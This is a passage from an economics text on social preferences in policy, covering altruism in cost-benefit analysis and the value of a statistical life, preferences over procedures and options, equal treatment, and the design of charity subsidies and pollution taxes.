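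The last row of the table also shows that the tax on high earners depends on $a$, which measures envy, or at least people's dislike of being behind. If $a$ were zero, nobody would mind the highest earner getting richer, and Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's corrective term at the top would vanish. The subsidy at the bottom depends in the same way on $b$, which is closer to sympathy. A planner who, for moral reasons, gave no weight to envy would therefore keep the subsidy and drop the tax.

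Epper and colleagues explain that people who dislike having less than others will pay higher taxes themselves if this narrows the gap between them and the rich. Their dislike therefore isn't always a wish to see others lose money while they lose none. The same people are less willing to give to charity, because a gift leaves them further behind.

Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's other models rely less on envy. People who want a low Gini index or a high minimum income aren't comparing themselves with anyone, and Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman suggest that such preferences could also stand for practical effects of inequality, such as crime. But the minimum-income model implies no corrective tax on high earners. To justify one without envy, a government would have to show either that people object to inequality whatever their own position, or that high incomes lead to crime, distrust or some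 other harm.

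## Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Before a government builds a flood wall or tightens a limit on pollution, its economists often estimate what the people affected would pay for the result. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) names this willingness to pay as its preferred measure of benefits in guidelines for its analysts. Economists add up these amounts, counting what people would pay to stop the project as negative, and compare the total with the cost. Richer people count for more because they can offer more, as in any test based on hypothetical compensation.

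Altruism also makes it unclear which benefits to count. If Helen would pay £40 for her own safety and another £20 for her neighbour's, her benefit could be counted as £40 or £60. The difference can be large. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, by Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Anne Forrest, in which people would pay on average about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

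### A project that leaves both people worse off

Suppose Helen and Owen live on a dark lane. Street lamps would cost £100, which they would split equally. Each values their own extra safety at £40 and would pay another £20 for the other's. The lamps fail a cost-benefit test that counts only the private values, which total £80, but pass if the altruistic amounts are included, because the total is then £120.

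Whether they should buy the lamps depends on the kind of altruism. If they are pure altruists, each values the other's safety at £20 because each counts a pound of benefit to the other as worth 50p, so each also counts a loss of 50p for every pound the other pays. If they care only about each other's safety, each ignores what the other pays.

| Effect on each person | Pure altruists | Altruists who care only about safety |
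|---|---|---|
| Own safety | +£40 | +£40 |
| Own payment | −£50 | −£50 |
| The other's safety | +£20 | +£20 |
| The other's payment | −£25 | £0 |
| Total | −£15 | +£10 |

Using the larger sum therefore justifies a project that makes two pure altruists worse off. Dividing the bill differently can't make both better off, because they lose £20 between them however they share it. If they care only about safety, both gain, and £120 is the right measure of the benefits.

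Bergstrom gives the example of a couple, Alice and Bob, thinking of renting a larger flat. If asked what they would pay for it, each counts their pleasure at the other's extra room but forgets that the other will pay more rent. Bergstrom suggests asking for the most each would pay if they split the cost equally. Helen and Owen would answer £40 if they were pure altruists and £60 if they cared only about safety, and both answers would be right. When some people gain much more than others, though, the right split to propose isn't obvious. Bergstrom also suggests a simpler method, asking people to ignore benefits to anyone else. That works for pure altruists, but it would undervalue the lamps if Helen and Owen cared only about safety.

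### Why pure altruism cancels out

Bergstrom first argued in 1982 that economists should leave pure altruism out of cost-benefit calculations. Bergstrom (2006) concludes that private valuations are appropriate if people who care about others respect those others' preferences.

The reason is easiest to see for a small project and a planner who adds up everyone's gains. Let $m_i$ be what person $i$ would pay for their own benefit and $t_i$ what they actually pay. Let $g_i$ be the social value of making person $i$ £1 better off, including the pleasure this gives to everyone who cares about $i$. The total gain is

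$$\sum_i g_i\,(m_i - t_i)$$

Altruism can make $g_i$ very large. But if the planner cannot raise welfare by moving money between people, $g_i$ must be the same number $g$ for everyone. The gain is then $g$ times (total private values minus total cost), so altruism changes the gain's size but not its sign.

Bergstrom proves half of the result without assuming anything about how money is distributed. If private values add up to more than the cost, the government can charge each person slightly less than their private value. Everyone is then privately better off, and pure altruists are also pleased for the others. If the government shares the cost differently, some people may lose, as with the road that passed Kaldor's test.

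The other half, that a project can't benefit everyone if it fails on private values, needs stronger conditions. Bergstrom assumes that no redistribution of money alone would benefit everyone, and that people value extra units of a good less as they get more of it. Even then, the test shows only whether a small increase or decrease could help. A large project can fail on private values and still benefit everyone if altruism makes up for some people's private losses.

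### When other people pay

These conditions matter most when the people who pay are not the people who benefit. Suppose the residents of a hostel would be willing to pay £80 between them for a safer road crossing. The crossing would cost £100, funded by charging 10p each to 1,000 richer taxpayers who never use that road. The taxpayers are pure altruists towards the residents. Each would give 0.13p to make the residents £1 better off, or £1.30 in total.

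| Policy | Residents' gain | Taxpayers' gain, after paying £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the crossing | £80 | £4 |
| Give the residents £100 in cash | £100 | £30 |

The crossing fails on private values, which total £80 against a cost of £100. Everybody still prefers it to doing nothing, though they would like a cash transfer even more. Bergstrom points out that when people want redistribution this much, even a wasteful project could count as an improvement if it came with a transfer of money. He therefore looks for a test that applies only after all the transfers everybody wants have been made.

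If the government can pay the residents directly, it should do that instead of building the crossing. But if it has no practical way to pay them, an economist who ignores the taxpayers' altruism would reject a crossing that everyone wants. When the gap between rich and poor is large, there are probably still transfers that many people would welcome, so private values are safer to use for assessing street lamps in a village of similar households than for assessing a national programme for the poor.

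### Caring about safety more than money

Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, builds on Bergstrom's 1982 result by considering altruism that isn't pure. He shows that economists should count the full amount people would pay for others' safety if and only if the people paying are indifferent to everything else that affects the others' utility.

Most altruists probably fall somewhere between Helen's two types, and Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extends the analysis to them. Long (2013), in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, explains the resulting formula, in which economists multiply a person's private value by

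$$\frac{1 + xs}{1 + xw}$$

Here $x$ is the number of other people she cares about. $s$ is what she would pay for a gain in one of these people's safety, as a share of what she would pay for the same gain in her own, and $w$ is what she would pay for one of them to have another £1.

For Helen, $x$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.5. If $w$ is also 0.5, she is a pure altruist and the multiplier is 1. If $w$ is zero, the multiplier is 1.5, which turns the £80 into £120. The lamps break even when $w$ is 0.2 and fail above that, so even a fairly weak concern for Owen's money can make the project fail. If she cared about his money but not his safety, the multiplier would be two-thirds, and the lamps would be worth less than they would be to two selfish people.

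The multiplier matters for public policy because governments put a monetary value on preventing deaths. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay £2 million for a project that should prevent one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. According to Long, the EPA used $9.1 million in 2011 and the US Transportation Department about $6 million, so doubling either figure to account for altruism would have added more than the difference between them.

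### Which kind of altruism people have

Researchers can distinguish the types of altruist by letting people choose between giving money and giving something safe or healthy. A pure altruist should prefer to give money, because the recipient can spend it on the safe or healthy thing or on something they want more.

In 2007 Fredric Jacobsson and colleagues asked people to donate to a diabetic patient who smoked. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) report in *Benevolence and the value of road safety* that 41 per cent were willing to give nicotine patches, but only 19 per cent of those would have given as much in cash. The rest would have given less. This is good evidence of paternalism towards smokers, though donors may trust a smoker's judgement about nicotine less than they trust most people's judgement about most things.

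Andersson and Lindberg's own evidence comes from a 1998 postal survey of 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, about 55 per cent of whom replied. The survey asked some of them to consider renting an imaginary device that would remove all risk of death or severe injury in the city's traffic for the person who used it, at a price between 200 and 20,000 kronor a year (about $25 to $2,500). Between 19 and 24 per cent said they would rent one for a relative or friend at the price offered. The survey then asked these people whether they would instead buy a voucher for the same amount, which the recipient could spend on the device or on anything else. Of this group, 14 to 18 per cent said yes.

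That suggests a concern for safety rather than for well-being as a whole. But another group in the survey considered a public programme that would remove the same risk for everybody in Örebro, paid for by a fee on everybody. This group would pay only 33 to 57 per cent as much for the programme as others would for a device that protected only themselves, although people who care about others' safety should value the programme more.

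Pure altruists might answer this way if they thought the programme would cost their neighbours more than it was worth to those neighbours. People might also distrust public programmes, or care about their friends but not about the rest of the city. Andersson and Lindberg thought a concern for safety was the most likely form of altruism, but they found the results too mixed to recommend using their values in policy.

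Long's survey of 496 Americans measured concern for other people's safety and concern for their wealth in the same way, so that any exaggeration would affect both. Each person divided ten safety devices between themselves and someone else, such as a cousin or a stranger. Each device reduced the user's risk of dying in the next ten years by 1 in 1,000. They also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average they gave away 4.34 devices but only 2.77 tickets.

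Long calculated a multiplier by simulating a society of 625 people with families, friends and strangers. The median multiplier was 7.3, but the calculation was so unstable that 6 of the 25 simulations gave a negative one, which would mean that altruists wanted to pay for someone's death. Long therefore relied on a simpler figure, the ratio of average concern for safety to average concern for wealth, which was about 2.2. He concluded that governments should roughly double the value of a statistical life.

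That conclusion is too strong. In Jones-Lee's formula, the multiplier approaches the ratio $s/w$ only when a person cares about very many others. Long's average gifts imply an $s$ of about 0.77 and a $w$ of about 0.38. The multiplier is then about 1.3 for someone who cares about one other person, and 1.7 for someone who cares about five. Long's participants were also sharing a windfall from an imaginary company, and might be less generous with their own money.

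Together, these studies make it unlikely that most altruism is pure, at least for health and safety. They support increasing the value of a statistical life, but they don't show by how much.

Children have no money of their own with which to express a private value, so economists have to rely on what parents would pay. In Örebro, the parents who answered, nearly all of them mothers, valued a child's safety at two to three times their own.

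### Whooping cranes

People may also pay to protect animals they never expect to see. Economists call this existence value, and it can reflect several motives. If Helen wants whooping cranes to survive for their own sake, the £10 she offers is a private value like any other and belongs in the sum. If she wants birdwatchers to enjoy the cranes, and respects how the birdwatchers themselves weigh cranes against money, her £10 is pure altruism and should be left out, because the birdwatchers' own offers already cover their enjoyment.

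Surveys rarely separate these motives. Thomas Stevens and colleagues went back to people who had said they would contribute to a fund for wild animals and asked them why. About 40 per cent wanted to do their fair share. Others liked knowing the animals would continue to exist, and others enjoyed giving to a good cause. This last motive, known as warm glow, might disappear if the government collected the same money as a tax.

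A typical survey asks for the most a household would pay for a programme that increases the number of whooping cranes by 10 per cent. Bergstrom notes that people could interpret this as asking how much they would give if the increase depended on them alone, or how much tax they would accept if people like them had to pay it too. He expects strong altruists to name a much larger amount under the first interpretation, and argues that cost-benefit analysis needs the answer under the second.

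The economist Michael Hanemann objected to excluding altruistic values, arguing that altruism is as legitimate a reason to pay as any other. Bergstrom's argument is compatible with this view. A pure altruist cares about what others pay as well as what they gain, so an economist who counts only the gains misdescribes the altruist's preferences.

### What governments count

Official values of a statistical life mostly exclude altruism. Dickie (2018), in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life*, defines the value by how much wealth people would give up for their own safety, and notes that agencies in the United States, Canada, the European Union and Britain routinely use this value. Brady (2008), in *The Value of Human Life*, argues that American agencies should also count altruism focused on safety.

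The main American guidance on regulatory analysis is Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew a 2023 revision in early 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. The 2003 circular follows much the same reasoning as Bergstrom and Jones-Lee. It tells agencies that they need not measure a general concern for other people's welfare, because that concern adds equally to benefits and costs. If there is evidence of selective altruism, agencies should consider it in both benefits and costs.

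In practice, the treatment of altruism depends heavily on how analysts estimate values. To value a lower risk of death, the EPA's guidelines allow them to use surveys, the precautions people take, or market data such as the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Those wages reflect what workers want for risks to themselves, and almost none of their concern for strangers. For the existence of species and ecosystems, the guidelines list only surveys, whose answers may include altruism of every kind. An agency could therefore, without deciding to, count altruism towards birdwatchers while ignoring altruism towards people with asthma.

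Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported in January that the EPA would stop calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets air pollution limits. This leaves out both what people would pay for their own health and what they would pay for other people's.

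## Caring about acts, procedures and options

Cost-benefit surveys usually ask what people would pay for a result, such as a safer road or more whooping cranes. People may also care about what they do themselves, the procedure behind a decision, or the options they had. An economist can separate these concerns from concern for outcomes by holding the outcome fixed and asking whether people still prefer one situation to another.

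### Three test cases

People may care about their own acts even when those acts don't change the outcome. Suppose the manager of a furniture shop asks Joan to tell a customer that his sofa will arrive on Friday, although it won't arrive until Monday. If she refuses, her colleague will tell him instead. Either way, the customer hears the same lie, the sofa comes on the same day and Joan keeps her job, but she may still prefer not to tell the lie herself. Warm glow is a more pleasant concern of the same kind. Two sisters who give £50 to charity from a joint account may each want to be the one who sends it. As Manski points out, people may also care about the acts of others. A passer-by, for example, might object to the lie whoever tells it.

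Suppose a council has one vacant allotment, which Anna and Ben both want, and Anna gets it. She might have won a draw, or the clerk might have chosen her because they are cousins. Ben gets no allotment either way, so if he would rather have lost a draw than been passed over for the clerk's cousin, he cares about the procedure.

Suppose Ruth spends a Sunday at home reading, as she had planned, and then learns that the police had closed her street, so she could not have gone out. If she minds this, she cares about her options.

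Real cases often combine these concerns. A woman who votes in a referendum that her side is certain to lose may value the act of voting, the fairness of the vote, or having had a say.

### Whether everything is really an outcome

The usual models list only consumption and leisure as outcomes, so they give Ruth the same utility whether or not the police close her street. This is a flaw in those models even though an economist could always add Ruth's confinement and Joan's lie to the list.

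Suzumura and Xu (2001), in *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Nonconsequentialism*, describe a situation as a pair $(x, A)$, where $x$ is the result and $A$ is the set of options from which the person chose it. People rank pairs, not just results. An extreme consequentialist is indifferent between $(x, A)$ and $(x, B)$ whatever else $A$ and $B$ contain. Someone values having options for their own sake if she prefers $(x, A)$ to $(x, \{x\})$, where $x$ was the only option, for at least one set $A$.

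Suzumura and Xu define three other types. A strong consequentialist looks at the result first and uses the number of options to break ties. A strong non-consequentialist does the reverse, and an extreme non-consequentialist considers only the number of options. Suppose a housing association offers flats to four people, one of each type. All except the extreme non-consequentialist would rather be offered only a large flat than only a small one.

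| Comparison | Extreme consequentialist | Strong consequentialist | Strong non-consequentialist | Extreme non-consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large flat as the only offer, or large flat chosen from three | Indifferent | Chosen from three | Chosen from three | Chosen from three |
| Large flat as the only offer, or small flat chosen from three | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Large flat as the only offer, or small flat as the only offer | Large | Large | Large | Indifferent |

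The pairs also show a problem that relabelling can't solve. When someone chooses among three flats, each flat is paired with the same set of three. The association can learn from her choice which flat she prefers, but not how much she values having three offers. To learn that, it would have to let her choose between sets of offers, or ask her. Manski's distinction between choosing under a policy and choosing the policy therefore applies to options as well as to the distribution of income.

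Counting options is a crude way to measure their value, as Suzumura and Xu acknowledge. A traveller who can choose between two identical cars has hardly any choice. If he has to go by car, he may feel worse about being denied a comfortable train he would prefer than about being denied a second identical car. People can also learn from the options they are offered. In an example of Sen's, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but not if he also offered you heroin and cocaine, because you would learn from the offer what sort of person he is. Someone who reacts to options in this way may care only about outcomes.

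Suzumura and Xu (2006), in *Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism*, apply the same approach to ultimatum games, in which responders reject an 8–2 division more often if the proposer could have offered 5 each. Here the options belong to the proposer, and the same division is worse for the responder when the proposer has more of them.

The 2006 paper also considers Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more alternatives can meet a few mild conditions unless one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Suzumura and Xu show that a suitable rule can exist if at least one person is always a strong consequentialist and another is always an extreme one. But their rule follows the strong consequentialist whenever that person prefers one result to another, and uses the extreme consequentialist's preferences only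 to settle ties. The strong consequentialist avoids being a dictator only because the rule ignores their wish for more options when two results are equally good. In any actual decision the available options are already fixed, so one person still gets the result they want, and a society would gain little from avoiding dictatorship in this way.

### Decisions that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, looked for people who care about their acts by varying the chance that an act would have any effect. Participants decided how much of a sum to give to an aid organisation and sealed their decisions in envelopes. A public random draw then determined whether the researchers opened an envelope and carried out the decision, or shredded it unread. If they shredded it, the organisation received a fixed amount regardless of the decision. Each participant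 faced only one probability and knew it in advance.

Someone who cares only about results should ignore this probability. If the decision takes effect with probability $p$, she chooses her gift $d$ to maximise

$$p\,u(d) + (1-p)\,u_0$$

where $u_0$ is her utility if the researchers shred the envelope. Her gift doesn't affect $u_0$, and $p$ multiplies the costs and benefits of giving equally. If £2 is her best gift when the decision is certain to count, it is also her best gift when there is only a one in ten chance. Chen and Schonger prove this for anyone who never picks a gamble when another gives better chances of a good result. Someone who cares only about duty doesn't react to the probability either, because her duty is the same whatever happens to the envelope.

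Only someone who cares about both should react. Suppose a woman thinks £2 is the best gift judged by its results, but feels that she ought to give £5. She loses $p(d-2)^2$ from moving away from £2 and $\tfrac{1}{4}(d-5)^2$ from falling short of her duty, so her best gift is

$$d = \frac{2p + 1.25}{p + 0.25}$$

She gives £2.60 if her decision is certain to count, £3.50 if it has a one in four chance of counting and £4.50 if the chance is one in twenty. She gives more as the chance falls because she is less likely to have to pay, which lowers the expected cost of doing her duty.

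Participants gave more as their decisions became more hypothetical. Gifts rose by 50 per cent in the laboratory and by 33 per cent in an online version, where the researchers saw every decision, including those that didn't count.

Shredding makes it unlikely that people were trying to impress the researchers. They might instead have wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, and so have given more to make up for the chance that it would get little. Chen and Schonger tested this with a version in which the charity received the whole sum if an envelope was shredded. People with such a target should then have given less as shredding became more likely, but participants did not. Participants' response times also gave no sign that they were thinking less carefully about decisions that probably wouldn't matter.

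A harder outcome-based explanation to exclude is that people write generous notes to feel generous, at little expected cost because the notes will probably be shredded. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have shown that people who care only about consequences, including their own moral identity, can behave as if some values were sacred to them. Whether the experiment found non-consequentialist preferences therefore depends on whether a good opinion of oneself counts as an outcome, which it doesn't in any standard tax model.

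These results also raise doubts about other evidence. Many experimenters carry out only one of a participant's many choices, and most surveys carry out none. If people act partly out of duty, both methods exaggerate what they would give up if a decision were certain to be carried out. Answers to hypothetical questions about health inequality or other people's safety could be exaggerated in this way.

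Chen and Schonger see a similar pattern in bone marrow registers. People are less likely to sign up if they belong to an ethnic group whose members are more likely to be called to donate. But volunteers can change their minds later, so signing up does not commit them in the way a sealed envelope does.

### Refusing to use bad means for a good end

In a charity experiment, the generous act is also the dutiful one. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) designed situations in which generosity and duty conflict. Participants first chose between sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer and giving €2 to another participant. With nothing else at stake, 93 per cent chose the charity. The researchers excluded the rest, then made the better result depend on doing something objectionable or giving up a gesture of principle. The final sample was 548 people, mostly students.

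| Situation | What people had to do for the better result | Share who did not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Pay another participant €2 to approve a larger donation | 20% |
| Tuberculosis treatment | Move money from patients in one Indian state, where it would save one life, to another, where it would save three | 22% |
| Group donation | Give €2 to someone instead of showing support for a donation that others had already cancelled | 32% |
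| Traffic lights | Save their own money by walking a figure on a screen through red lights, against the rules of the task | 37% |
| Lie | Tell another participant a lie that would cost them €2 | 39% |
| Statement | Declare anonymously that they supported the destruction of the environment | 44% |

Confusion doesn't explain much of this, because when a separate group faced versions in which the honest or principled choice also led to the better result, between 88 and 96 per cent made it. Real stakes made no clear difference. In the tuberculosis case, 24 per cent refused to move the money when the researchers might carry out the decision, compared with 21 per cent when it was hypothetical.

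Some refusals may still reflect a concern for outcomes. Participants who refused to lie saved the other person €2, and may also have thought that being deceived is bad for someone even if they never find out. The bribe is a cleaner case because the other participant ended up with €2 whether or not they received a bribe, and paying it raised the donation from €15 to €20. Refusing therefore cost the charity €5 and made nobody richer. In the group donation, the gesture of support cost another person €2 and couldn't bring the donation back. In both cases, the only outcome that could justify the choice was how people felt about themselves.

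People don't seem to have a stable tendency to put either principle or results first. The correlation between choices in any two of the six situations was no higher than 0.2. About 10 per cent of participants chose the better result every time, and almost nobody put principle first in five or six situations. The same people were much more consistent when they divided money between themselves and others, but their generosity did not predict whether they would lie or bribe. A planner therefore couldn't use one question to measure how much people care about duty and apply the answer to every situation.

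### Keeping control and having a say

People may want to make a decision themselves because they expect to choose better than someone else would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether people also value control for its own sake by measuring how much money they would give up to keep it.

In their game, a "principal" can choose a project herself or leave the choice to an "agent", who prefers a different version of it. Whoever decides also chooses how much effort to pay for, and effort sets the probability of success. The principal states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would let the agent decide. At that level, she is indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. If she keeps control, she faces a lottery over payoffs that depends on her own choices, and if she gives it up, she faces one that depends on the agent's.

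Later, the researchers showed her the same two lotteries without mentioning the game, and found the certain sum she considered as good as each. If she valued control only for the money it brought, the two sums would be equal. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bartling and colleagues report that principals valued the agent's lottery on average 16.7 per cent more than their own. A principal whose own lottery was worth £100 would typically have kept control unless the agent's was worth at least about £117. This premium appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the amount at stake.

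Distrust of the agent can't explain this, because the principal names the effort she requires, so she doesn't have to guess what he will do. Her attitudes to risk and to the agent's payoff should affect both halves of the experiment equally. But some people may feel luckier when they are in charge, even if the odds are the same, and this mistaken belief about outcomes could look like a taste for control.

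The experiment also doesn't show what kind of control people want. Psychologists distinguish a need for power from a need for autonomy, which is freedom from the control of others. A principal who keeps the decision gets both, because her choice also determines what the agent can earn. The difference matters to a planner, who could give everyone more autonomy but not power over everyone else.

Most political decisions affect too many people for anyone to control them alone, but people can take part. Suzumura and Xu cite happiness research by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who found in 2004 that people care about procedures as well as outcomes, especially their rights to participate in decisions. Outcomes are harder to hold fixed in this kind of research than in a laboratory. If people are happier in places where they vote on more issues, the reason may be that the votes led to better schools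 and roads. Comparing citizens with foreign residents of the same town helps, because both live with the same decisions but often only citizens can vote. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and some decisions may favour those who voted.

### Equal treatment

For governments, the most important preference about procedures is probably the wish for equal treatment. In a 1980 textbook that Manski quotes, Atkinson and Stiglitz defined horizontal equity as the principle that "those who are in all relevant senses identical should be treated identically". They found that economists had understood it in three ways. To see how these differ, suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and two identical patients. A full course cures the disease and half a course does nothing.

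| How economists understand horizontal equity | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| It follows from maximising welfare, so it applies only when equal treatment does the most good | Give the whole course to one patient |
| It is a separate principle of justice, to weigh against welfare | Give it to one patient, unless the unfairness outweighs the cure |
| It limits what governments may do, however much good they could achieve | Give it to neither, unless a lottery counts as equal treatment |

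The three usually agree about taxation. Suppose twins earn £50,000 each and the government needs £20,000 from them. If each twin's utility is the logarithm of income, total utility is higher when both pay £10,000 than when one pays the full £20,000. The hospital case is different because nobody can usefully divide the drug.

Manski separates two meanings of equal treatment that the hospital would have to choose between. If it tosses a coin, it treats the patients equally beforehand (ex ante), because each has the same chance of getting the drug, but not afterwards (ex post), because only one gets it. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards. Two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax, and a government could not defend charging one of them double on the grounds that both had faced the same odds. Atkinson and Stiglitz noted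 that some people would consider equal chances "unacceptable and even, indeed, unconstitutional as a basis for taxation".

Yet Americans accept equal chances in many other areas. Manski's examples include random tax audits, drug tests, airport screening, jury service, the Green Card lottery and the draft lottery during the Vietnam War. One possible reason is that these burdens and benefits are hard to divide. A government can take a little money from everyone, but it can't send everyone to war for a few days or give everyone a fraction of a Green Card. Auditing every taxpayer would be very expensive, and if the government announced in advance whom it would audit, everyone else could cheat safely.

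Medical trials also depend on treating similar patients differently, because researchers learn by comparing them. Ethical rules allow this only when nobody knows in advance which treatment is better. Manski argues that a planner might also treat similar patients differently outside a trial. Suppose an old drug cures 50 per cent of patients, and a new one might cure anything from 30 to 90 per cent. Using only the old drug could leave the cure rate 40 percentage points below what the better drug would achieve, and using only the new one could leave it 20 points below. If the planner gives the new drug to two-thirds of patients at random, the worst possible shortfall is about 13 points. Someone who insists that similar patients end up with the same drug would have to accept a worst possible shortfall of at least 20 points.

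Preferring a lottery doesn't prove that someone cares about procedures. Ben may prefer a draw for the allotment because it gives him a chance of winning, which is a concern about outcomes. To isolate the effect of the procedure, a researcher would have to keep his chance the same, for example by comparing a public draw with a decision by a clerk who is equally likely to be Anna's cousin or Ben's. If he still prefers the draw, his chance of getting the allotment can't be the reason.

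Governments also have to decide what they are trying to equalise. If a treatment works better for some groups of patients than for others, a health service can't give every group both the same rate of treatment and the same health. Manski describes a 2003 paper in which Dominitz found a similar conflict in police searches for drugs. If offending rates differ between groups, the police can't simultaneously equalise search rates, the share of searches that find drugs, and the treatment of both innocent and guilty people. Equality between groups can hide inequality within them. If half the children of every ethnic group had access to a good school, the groups would have equal opportunities, but the other half of each group would still lack that access.

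Satisfying a preference for equal treatment can make outcomes worse. Major American medical centres have stopped using race to predict kidney disease, after an influential 2021 recommendation. Some supporters of such changes object to treating patients differently by race, while others argue that doing so leads to worse care for minorities, which is a concern about outcomes. Manski and his colleagues reply that if race helps to predict an illness, leaving it out makes predictions less accurate, whatever the reason for the association. Nobody knows how much accuracy patients would be willing to give up for a procedure that ignores race.

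## Policy when people care how outcomes come about

Preferences about acts, procedures and options can change how people respond to a tax or a grant, and what a planner should count as a gain. For example, a donor who enjoys giving reacts to government spending differently from one who only wants the poor to have enough to eat.

### Grants that replace gifts

Suppose Helen and Owen each have £90 and decide separately how much to give to a food bank. They are pure altruists, so they care about the total it receives, $G$, and not about who gave the money. Each has the utility function $\ln c + \ln G$, where $c$ is what they keep. Each gives until keeping another pound would be worth as much to them as giving it, which happens when $c$ equals $G$. Both therefore give £30, and the food bank receives £60.

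The government now taxes each of them £10 and passes the £20 to the food bank. Helen and Owen each cut their gift to £20, so the food bank still has £60 and they still keep £60 each. The grant has displaced private gifts pound for pound. Peter Warr proved a version of this result in 1982, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised it in 1986.

The result depends on who pays. If the government took the £20 from a neighbour who gives nothing, Helen and Owen would each cut their gifts to about £23, and the food bank would get about £67 in total. If it took £40 from each of them, they would both stop giving and the food bank would get £80. They would both prefer that to the original £60, because each would know that the other was paying too.

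James Andreoni argued in 1990 that people also get a warm glow from their own gifts. If Helen and Owen get no warm glow from paying taxes, a grant no longer replaces their gifts completely. Let $g$ be a person's own gift. The table shows what happens under three utility functions after Helen and Owen each pay the £10 tax.

| Utility | Gift each before the tax | Gift each after the tax | Food bank's total after the tax |
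|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism: $\ln c + \ln G$ | £30 | £20 | £60 |
| Both motives: $\ln c + \frac{1}{2}\ln G + \frac{1}{4}\ln g$ | £30 | £23.90 | £67.80 |
| Warm glow alone: $\ln c + \frac{1}{2}\ln g$ | £30 | £26.70 | £73.30 |

Before the tax, Helen and Owen give the same amount in every row, so a government couldn't predict the effect of its grant from the size of their gifts.

Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *Sleep and redistribution preferences*, tried to separate altruism from warm glow in a survey of about 3,500 people in Japan. They asked respondents to imagine earning more than five times as much as 80 per cent of the population, and to say what share of their income they would accept paying in tax if it went directly to those poorer people. They then asked whether the answer would change if the poor received twice what the taxpayer paid. In their model, an altruist would accept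 a higher tax, and someone who cared only about warm glow would give the same answer. Nearly 65 per cent gave the same answer, about 10 per cent accepted a higher tax and 20 per cent wanted to pay less.

These answers do not show that most people pay for the warm glow. If each pound did twice as much, an altruist with a fixed target for helping the poor could reach it with a lower tax, and an altruist whose utility depended on the logarithm of what her own tax delivers would not change her answer. Some of the people who wanted to pay less had also never wanted to pay anything. About 30 per cent of respondents first chose 1 per cent, the lowest answer the survey allowed, and about 40 per cent of those then asked for a lower tax.

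### How much to subsidise giving

A government can also encourage gifts, for instance by making them tax-deductible. The best subsidy depends on whether the government counts the donor's warm glow from giving as part of welfare.

Suppose the first pound the food bank receives does £1.50 of good, and each further pound does 1p less. Helen is the only donor, and she gives just for the warm glow. Her first pound gives her £1.20 of warm glow, and each further pound gives her 1p less. With no subsidy she gives £20, because the next pound would bring her only £1 of warm glow, no more than she gives up.

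| | Warm glow counts | Warm glow doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Best gift | £85 | £50 |
| Good done by the last pound | £0.65 | £1.00 |
| Helen's warm glow from the last pound | £0.35 | £0.70 |
| Subsidy needed for each pound given | £0.65 | £0.30 |

A gift that costs £1 is worthwhile if the good it does is worth more than £1, counting the giver's warm glow as part of that good only if warm glow belongs in social welfare. In 2006 Peter Diamond asked whether it does, and analysed how the tax system should treat gifts with and without it.

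Governments can also fund the food bank directly. If a government counts warm glow and is still paying a grant, it can do better by replacing a pound of the grant with a pound from Helen, because the same people eat and she enjoys giving. A government that ignores warm glow may also prefer gifts, because it can get £50 to the food bank by paying Helen a £15 subsidy, which means raising less in taxes that discourage work.

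Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner (2024), in *Charity, Status, and Optimal Taxation*, studied this choice in a model based on Mirrlees's. They found that if giving involves no transaction costs, a government should subsidise it until gifts have replaced all of its own contributions, whether or not it counts warm glow. A flat-rate subsidy is best if the government counts warm glow, but the marginal subsidy should rise with income if it doesn't. The flat rate fits the example, where the 65p subsidy equals the good that the last pound does, which would be the same whoever gave it.

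People may also compete over gifts. If Helen's large donation makes Owen look mean, the best subsidy is lower when warm glow counts. If people compete over cars and houses instead, a higher subsidy can draw money away from that competition. An earlier version of the paper by Aronsson and colleagues adds that larger transaction costs reduce the best subsidy. If a charity spends 20p of every pound on fundraising, Helen's £50 buys only £40 of food, and the government might do better to pay for the food itself. The case for replacing government spending with gifts is therefore much weaker for real charities, which have to spend money to find donors.

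### A pollution tax for people who already hold back

Some people cut their own pollution even though doing so makes no noticeable difference to the total. One explanation is that they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) describes people who give some weight to the answer and the rest to their own material payoff. It shows that evolution can favour such preferences when people can't observe each other's.

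Eichner and Pethig (2020), in *Kantians Defy the Economists’ Mantra of Uniform Pigovian Emissions Taxes*, apply the idea to pollution. Suppose $m$ households burn coal. A household that burns $y$ bags, at a price $p$ and a tax $t$ per bag, has the utility function

$$u = B(y) - (p+t)\,y - (1-k)\,H(m\bar y) - k\,H(my)$$

where $B$ is the benefit of the coal, $\bar y$ is the average number of bags burned, and $H$ is the harm that each household suffers from total pollution. The number $k$ is the weight on what would happen if everyone acted alike. A selfish household has a $k$ of zero.

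In a large population, one household's coal doesn't change $\bar y$. The household therefore burns coal until the benefit of another bag is

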